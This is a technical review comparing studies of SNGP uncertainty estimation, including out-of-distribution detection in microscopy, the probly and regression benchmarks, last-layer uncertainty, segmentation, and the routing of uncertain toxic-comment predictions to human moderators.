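Meleti and Nirschl (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Image Classification in Biomedical Imaging Using Spectral-Normalized Neural Gaussian Processes*, trained versions of ResNet-18, a small residual network, to classify microscope images of either white blood cells or amyloid plaques, which are protein deposits in the brain. They tested each model on 1,000 images of the kind it was trained on and 1,000 from another dataset, and measured how well the maximum softmax probability separated the two sets. The table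 gives the AUROCs.

| Test images | Trained on blood cells: plain | SNGP | Trained on plaques: plain | SNGP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells, second dataset | 0.957 | 0.981 | 0.497 | 0.856 |
| Plaques, second dataset | 0.831 | 0.992 | 0.464 | 0.448 |
| Colorectal tissue, 2016 | 0.488 | 0.971 | 0.703 | 0.879 |
| Colorectal tissue, 2018 | 0.394 | 0.998 | 0.664 | 0.845 |
| Heart tissue | 0.386 | 1.000 | 0.857 | 0.961 |
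| The other model's training set | 0.613 | 0.992 | 0.710 | 0.905 |

The plain blood-cell network was usually more confident about heart tissue than about blood cells, which is why its AUROC is below 0.5. A dense output layer can fail in this way, as it did at the point (10, 0) in the two-feature example. Monte Carlo dropout with ten passes raised the AUROC for heart tissue to 0.495 but improved the other scores by less than 0.04.

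Meleti and Nirschl also measured how different each dataset looks from the training images, using the Fréchet Inception distance, which compares the statistics of two image collections. Over the five datasets closest to the blood-cell images, the plain network's AUROC fell steadily from 0.957 to 0.386 as the distance grew, but it was 0.831 on the sixth and most distant dataset.

SNGP gave no improvement when the plaque model was tested on the second plaque dataset. The two datasets look alike and have the same classes, so a good model's confidence may not need to drop. Accuracy on the second dataset would show whether the confidence was justified, but the paper doesn't report it. The paper also omits accuracy on the second blood-cell dataset, so SNGP's 0.981 there could mean that it flags another laboratory's images even when it classifies them correctly.

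SNGP was nearly as accurate as the plain network on familiar blood cells (98.1% versus 98.4%), and both had an ECE below 0.005. SNGP took 12% longer than the plain network per blood-cell image and 6% longer per plaque image, far less than the 60% that Liu and colleagues measured in 2020.

These results are strong, but the shifts are easy to detect. Heart muscle looks very different from a blood smear, and a score based on distances between hidden features might have separated them just as well. The study doesn't include such a score, a deep ensemble or temperature scaling. It also doesn't report the spectral norm bound, the number of random features or the kernel amplitude, and it doesn't test the GP layer and spectral normalization separately.

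### The probly benchmark

Hofman and colleagues compared SNGP with a plain network and 22 other methods, averaging over three runs. They used a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. For SNGP, they used 1,024 random features, a spectral norm bound of 6 and a ridge factor of 1, and drew 100 samples of the logits for each prediction.

One of their tasks was selective prediction, in which a model may decline to answer the inputs it is least sure about. The score is the accuracy on the remaining inputs, averaged over every possible share of refusals, so it depends on both how accurate the model is and how well it ranks its predictions by uncertainty. A model with accuracy a scores a if it refuses at random and a(1 − log a) if it refuses all its mistakes first. For a model that is right 80% of the time, these scores are 0.80 and 0.98.

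The others were near and far out-of-distribution detection. On ImageNet, the near images came from classes that people could easily confuse with the training classes, and from a set of photographs that people had checked one by one to make sure they showed none of the 1,000 training classes. The far images were textures and wildlife.

| Method | ImageNet: selective | Near AUROC | Far AUROC | CIFAR-10: selective | Near AUROC | Far AUROC |
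|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.927 | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.993 | 0.872 | 0.912 |
| Plain, temperature-scaled | 0.914 | 0.788 | 0.803 | 0.994 | 0.874 | 0.919 |
| SNGP | 0.892 | 0.752 | 0.767 | 0.991 | 0.847 | 0.884 |
| Deep ensemble of 10 | 0.935 | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.997 | 0.901 | 0.928 |
| Ten output layers, shared hidden layers | 0.902 | 0.681 | 0.733 | 0.994 | 0.502 | 0.498 |

SNGP ranked fourth from last in selective prediction on ImageNet. It did worse on all six measures than a temperature-scaled softmax, a baseline that Liu and colleagues left out of their main experiments.

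Part of SNGP's ImageNet deficit may come from the training procedure. The networks started from pretrained weights and were fine-tuned for only 20 epochs. The plain network could presumably keep its pretrained output layer, while SNGP had to learn a new one. But this can't be the whole explanation, because SNGP also did worse than the plain network on CIFAR-10, where all the networks were trained from scratch.

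DDU, which fits Gaussians to the hidden features, also uses spectral normalization and reached 0.899 and 0.935 on the two CIFAR-10 detection tasks, so spectral normalization isn't an obvious cause of SNGP's poor results either. The remaining possible causes are SNGP's output layer and the way the benchmark turned its output into a score.

### How the score and amplitude change the ranking

Liu and colleagues (2022) found that SNGP had a small advantage in detecting unfamiliar images with a CIFAR-10 model. The three studies used settings that differ in several ways.

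| | Liu and colleagues, 2022 | Meleti and Nirschl | Hofman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Wide ResNet 28-10 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 |
| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Blood cells | CIFAR-10 |
| Bound c | 6 | Not given | 6 |
| Kernel amplitude | Tuned, 20 | Not given | None listed |
| Detection score | Maximum probability | Maximum probability | Mutual information |
| Plain network's AUROC | 0.946 | 0.386 to 0.957 | 0.912 |
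| SNGP's AUROC | 0.960 | 0.971 to 1.000 | 0.884 |

Both CIFAR-10 studies used a bound of 6, so the bound can't explain the difference between their results. The detection score and the amplitude are more likely explanations. The probly benchmark scored SNGP by the mutual information between the label and the sampled logits. A plain network has only one set of logits, so its mutual information is always zero, and the benchmark must have scored it some other way.

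For two classes, suppose that the gap between the logits has a small variance v and the model gives one class probability p. The mutual information is then approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, v\, p(1-p).$$

The factor p(1 − p) suppresses the signal from the variance whenever the model is confident. Take an unfamiliar input with a mean logit gap of 5.5 and an unscaled variance of 1, and a familiar but ambiguous one with a gap of 0 and a variance of 0.1. Numerical integration gives:

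| Input | Mutual information, amplitude 1 | Mutual information, amplitude 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar, confident | 0.003 | 0.24 |
| Familiar, ambiguous | 0.012 | 0.15 |

The detector wrongly gives the familiar input a higher score than the unfamiliar one when the amplitude is 1, but ranks them correctly when it is 20. Liu and colleagues' finding that the amplitude has little effect on detection therefore may not hold for this score.

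This may explain the detection results, but SNGP also did badly at selective prediction, which used the entropy of the averaged probabilities and so doesn't have the same problem. Running the probly models again with a tuned amplitude and maximum probability would show how much of the deficit comes from the configuration. Until then, the benchmark is good evidence that SNGP can do worse than a plain softmax with plausible default settings, but weaker evidence about a tuned SNGP.

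### Regression with known uncertainty

Wizgall and colleagues used simulated targets in their benchmark to work out how uncertain a model should be about a particular input, which detection tests don't show. They drew the true functions from a GP, a sum of decision trees or a small Bayesian neural network, so they could determine which functions were still plausible given the training data.

They define a model's epistemic uncertainty at an input as its expected squared error over those plausible functions, leaving out the noise in the targets:

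$$\text{EU}(x) = \sigma_f^2(x) + \big(\hat{y}(x) - m(x)\big)^2.$$

Here m and σ_f² are the mean and variance of the plausible functions' values at x, and ŷ is the model's prediction. If the mean is 2, the variance is 0.5 and the prediction is 3, the epistemic uncertainty is 1.5. The variance alone would leave out the other 1.0, which is the squared difference between the prediction and the mean.

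The benchmark has 312 combinations of dataset, source of functions, noise pattern and coverage of the input space, each repeated ten times. For each combination, Wizgall and colleagues tuned every method by its likelihood on held-out data. For SNGP, they tuned the number of random features (512, 1,024 or 2,048), the ridge factor, the length scale and the spectral norm bound. The training sets had between 336 and 4,771 examples, so there was little risk of the variance starvation seen with a million points.

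SNGP's variance had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the true epistemic uncertainty, near the top of a range from 0.16 to 0.69. These are the most favourable third-party results for SNGP apart from the medical ones. Because the variance was used directly as the score, an untuned amplitude could not lower the correlation, whereas it can hurt a classifier scored by mutual information.

SNGP's estimates of label noise and epistemic uncertainty had a correlation of 0.46, but the true quantities are also correlated, because noisy observations do less to narrow down the function. The average correlation between the true variance σ_f² and the noise was 0.42, only slightly lower than SNGP's. The gap was larger, at 0.17, under the full definition of epistemic uncertainty, which includes the model's own error.

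### Red wine, white wine and distance

Wizgall and colleagues also trained the methods on the chemical measurements of white wines and tested whether they could detect red ones. On all the test wines, SNGP's variance had an AUROC of 0.976, slightly below the 0.982 of the plain Mahalanobis distance computed from the raw measurements.

They then selected red and white test wines that were equally far from the training data. Distance alone is nearly useless for telling these reds and whites apart, but they still differ in their combinations of measurements, for example because the reds have less sulphur dioxide and more acidity.

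| Method | All wines | Wines matched for distance |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.982 | 0.537 |
| SNGP | 0.976 | 0.547 |
| Deep kernel learning | 0.867 | 0.469 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.968 | 0.666 |
| Classifier trained to tell red from white | 0.997 | 0.954 |

SNGP worked as designed but did little beyond that. When distance from the training data was no longer informative, its AUROC for detecting the red wines fell almost to chance, while the ensemble still had some ability to detect them.

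The benchmark can be used to check whether the model should have been more uncertain about these red wines. When the true functions came from a GP, the true variance was 1.36 times as high on the matched reds as on the matched whites. The ensemble's variance was 1.49 times as high, but SNGP's was 0.85 times as high, so it was lower on the reds when it should have been higher. Even the true variance would have reached an AUROC of only 0.643, because most of the differences between red and white wine are unrelated to the regression's uncertainty.

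Yet SNGP tracked changes in the true variance from wine to wine better than the ensemble did. After removing the effect of distance, its correlation with the true variance was 0.76, compared with 0.37 for the ensemble. Estimating epistemic uncertainty well is different from detecting OOD inputs well. However, the matched comparison uses only 134 wines of each colour and a single pair of datasets.

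### Where spectral normalization helped

In the same benchmark, spectral normalization improved the estimates of the four methods that use a single network's features. This is the best evidence that it can do what Liu and colleagues intended, but it is indirect evidence for SNGP, which was not among the eight methods in this part of the study.

To find out why, Wizgall and colleagues took many pairs of nearby inputs and measured the rank correlation between the inputs' distance from each other and their features' distance from each other. Spectral normalization raised this correlation by 0.21 on average. A strong penalty on large weights raised it by only 0.01, so not every regularizer produces this effect.

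One of the four methods was a Laplace approximation over the last layer, which is close to SNGP without the random cosine features. With this method, uncertainty improved more on datasets where normalization preserved distances better. The same was true of a variant with a GP prior on the network's outputs. There was no such relation for the other two methods, so normalization must have helped them in some other way.

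Better predictions are one possible explanation. With the last-layer Laplace method, spectral normalization cut the squared error to 48% of the plain network's, and the weight penalty cut it to 70%. The plain networks were evidently overfitting badly.

These results conflict with the 2022 CIFAR experiments, where removing spectral normalization from SNGP made almost no difference. Different settings may again explain the conflict. Wizgall and colleagues searched for bounds between 0.5 and 3, while the developers used 6 for images. Wizgall and colleagues also used networks without downsampling or batch normalization, which can undo the constraint. Spectral normalization was therefore much more likely to have an effect. The bi-Lipschitz theorem still doesn't strictly apply, because these networks put a ReLU after each skip connection is added, and that ReLU can map different inputs to the same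 output.

Deeper networks preserved distances less well and usually gained more from normalization, so Wizgall and colleagues suggest that normalization may matter even more in large networks. The networks they tested had at most four residual blocks. The CIFAR network, which has twelve, showed no such benefit, though its normalization used a looser bound.

An earlier benchmark, *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021), is consistent with the CIFAR results. It trained SNGP on MNIST digits with bounds of different strictness, then rotated the test digits by up to 180 degrees in steps of 20. Stricter bounds did not reliably improve calibration. Only one of the four single-pass methods in the experiment clearly benefited from stronger regularization, and that method is unrelated to SNGP.

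### Is the last layer enough?

SNGP treats its hidden layers as if they were known exactly. Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?*, asked how much a model loses by doing that. (They are a different group from the one behind deep kernel learning.)

Their comparison starts from a trained network with weights θ̂ and approximates it by a function that is linear in the weights:

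$$\tilde{f}(x) = f_{\hat\theta}(x) + J(x)\,(\theta - \hat\theta),$$

where J(x) says how much the output changes when each weight changes slightly. A Gaussian prior on θ turns this into a GP with the kernel J(x)J(x′)ᵀ. If θ includes only the last layer's weights, the kernel is the inner product of the hidden features, the linear kernel of the "neural linear" models. If it includes every weight, the kernel is the neural tangent kernel. Everything else is the same in both cases, so the comparison isolates the effect of leaving out the earlier layers.

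The theoretical part compares the kernels by marginal likelihood, for networks with random weights, as the layer widths and the number of training examples N grow in a fixed proportion. Both kernels can reach the best possible value when the width is much larger than N, but only the full-network kernel can when N is much larger than the width.

This second case is the normal one for large datasets. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features in its last layer, and ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, or about 625 per feature. Wilson and colleagues overlook this exception in their own theorem when they write in their conclusion that they found no regime in which the last-layer kernel fits worse.

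They argue that the exception disappears with training. In experiments on small networks, the last-layer kernel started with a worse marginal likelihood than the full kernel and ended with a better one. However, marginal likelihood is no longer informative by the end of training. It combines a fit term, which here covers only the trained network's errors, with the complexity penalty that made deep kernels draw features together. Once the network fits its training data, the score depends almost entirely on the penalty, so a smaller kernel scores better. For a single training point with a noise variance of 0.01, the penalty is 0.00 if the kernel value is 1, −1.10 if it is 0.1 and −2.30 if it is zero. The kernel with no epistemic uncertainty therefore gets the best score. The theory gives little support to using the last layer in trained networks, and the case for it depends on the experiments.

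Wilson and colleagues draw samples from either GP by starting from randomly perturbed weights and training the linear approximation to match the targets or, for classification, the original network's logits. Solutions from different starting weights differ where the data don't constrain them, and their spread measures the uncertainty.

The last-layer version had better NLL on seven of nine regression datasets, although most of the differences were within the variation between runs. On four image datasets, including ImageNet, neither version was consistently better at separating correct predictions from mistakes or from OOD images. The difference in resource use was most striking for a film-review sentiment classifier built on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters.

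| Uncertain weights | AUROC, correct against wrong | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| All layers | 0.842 ± 0.015 | 2.55 hours | 71 GB |
| Last layer only | 0.823 ± 0.025 | 0.26 hours | 21 GB |

The difference in AUROC is within the noise, and the last-layer version took a tenth of the time. It is a GP head on a language model, but with a linear kernel and no spectral normalization, and GPT-2 is very small by current standards.

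Wilson and colleagues answer yes to their question. They also suggest that epistemic uncertainty comes from how a network uses its features rather than from the features themselves. The experiments support the first conclusion only for this pair of methods, and the second is too strong. Linearizing a network, even with all its weights included, describes small changes around one trained solution. If that solution maps an unfamiliar input to familiar features, adding uncertainty around the solution may not restore the difference.

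Gillis and Trappenberg classify SNGP as a method that shares its hidden layers and treats only the last one as uncertain. They argue that the strongest uncertainty comes only from separately trained full networks, which reach different solutions that agree on the training data and disagree elsewhere. This is compatible with the view of Wilson and colleagues, though it sounds like the opposite, because Wilson and colleagues compared two descriptions of a single solution. In their own image tests, deep ensembles did best wherever running them was feasible.

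The probly results show that last-layer uncertainty estimates can fail badly. With a CIFAR-10 model, ten output layers on shared hidden layers detected unfamiliar images no better than chance, while ten separate networks scored 0.901 and 0.928. Output layers that learn from identical features solve almost the same problem and probably end up with almost the same weights, so their disagreement is a poor measure of uncertainty. SNGP avoids this weakness because it calculates how well the data constrain the weights and doesn't rely on disagreement between trained copies.

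In the regression benchmark, the last-layer Laplace method improved substantially once spectral normalization made its features preserve distances, and several normalized methods came close to SNGP. These results suggest that the number of uncertain layers matters less than what the features preserve. Uncertainty in the last layer alone can be enough when the features still contain the relevant difference between inputs and that difference is one of distance. For red wines that were unusual only in their combination of measurements, disagreement between whole networks was more useful.

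### Street scenes and comment moderation

*On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) compared uncertainty methods on semantic segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel of an image. The images were real photographs and driving-simulator images of street scenes, with added corruptions. SNGP was the only single-pass method whose uncertainty estimates were consistently better than the entropy of an ordinary softmax. Methods that fit a distribution to the hidden features did particularly badly on the simulated scenes. Ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout were better calibrated than most single-pass methods.

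That ordering is almost the reverse of the probly benchmark's on CIFAR-10, where DDU, which fits a distribution to the features, beat the softmax and SNGP did not. Segmentation may be harder for such methods. Unlike SNGP, DDU has to model the features at every position in the image, and in this study it did so by assuming that the distribution was the same everywhere and that positions were independent.

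The other study, *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), concerns online comment moderation, where a classifier estimates whether each comment is toxic and human moderators have time to check only some of them. The obvious strategy is to show moderators the comments with the highest toxicity scores. The alternative is to show them the comments the model is least certain about and let the model classify the rest.

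The second strategy gave better results for the combined system of model and moderators, across various models and amounts of moderator time. If a well-calibrated model gives a comment a 99% probability of being toxic, a moderator will overturn the decision about once in a hundred times. At 50%, the model is as likely to be wrong as right, so reviewing those comments is a much better use of the moderator's time. The paper introduces Review Efficiency, a measure of how well a model picks out the examples that need checking, and finds that the quality of the predictions matters as well as the quality of the uncertainty.

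Ordinary softmax probabilities are enough to follow this strategy. SNGP can improve on them only by changing the order in which moderators see the comments. As in the earlier example with logit gaps of 4 and 2, a large kernel amplitude could move a confident prediction about unfamiliar slang ahead of a doubtful one about familiar language, while a small amplitude would leave the order unchanged. The user has to tune this amplitude, and its value can determine whether the GP layer changes which comments people review.
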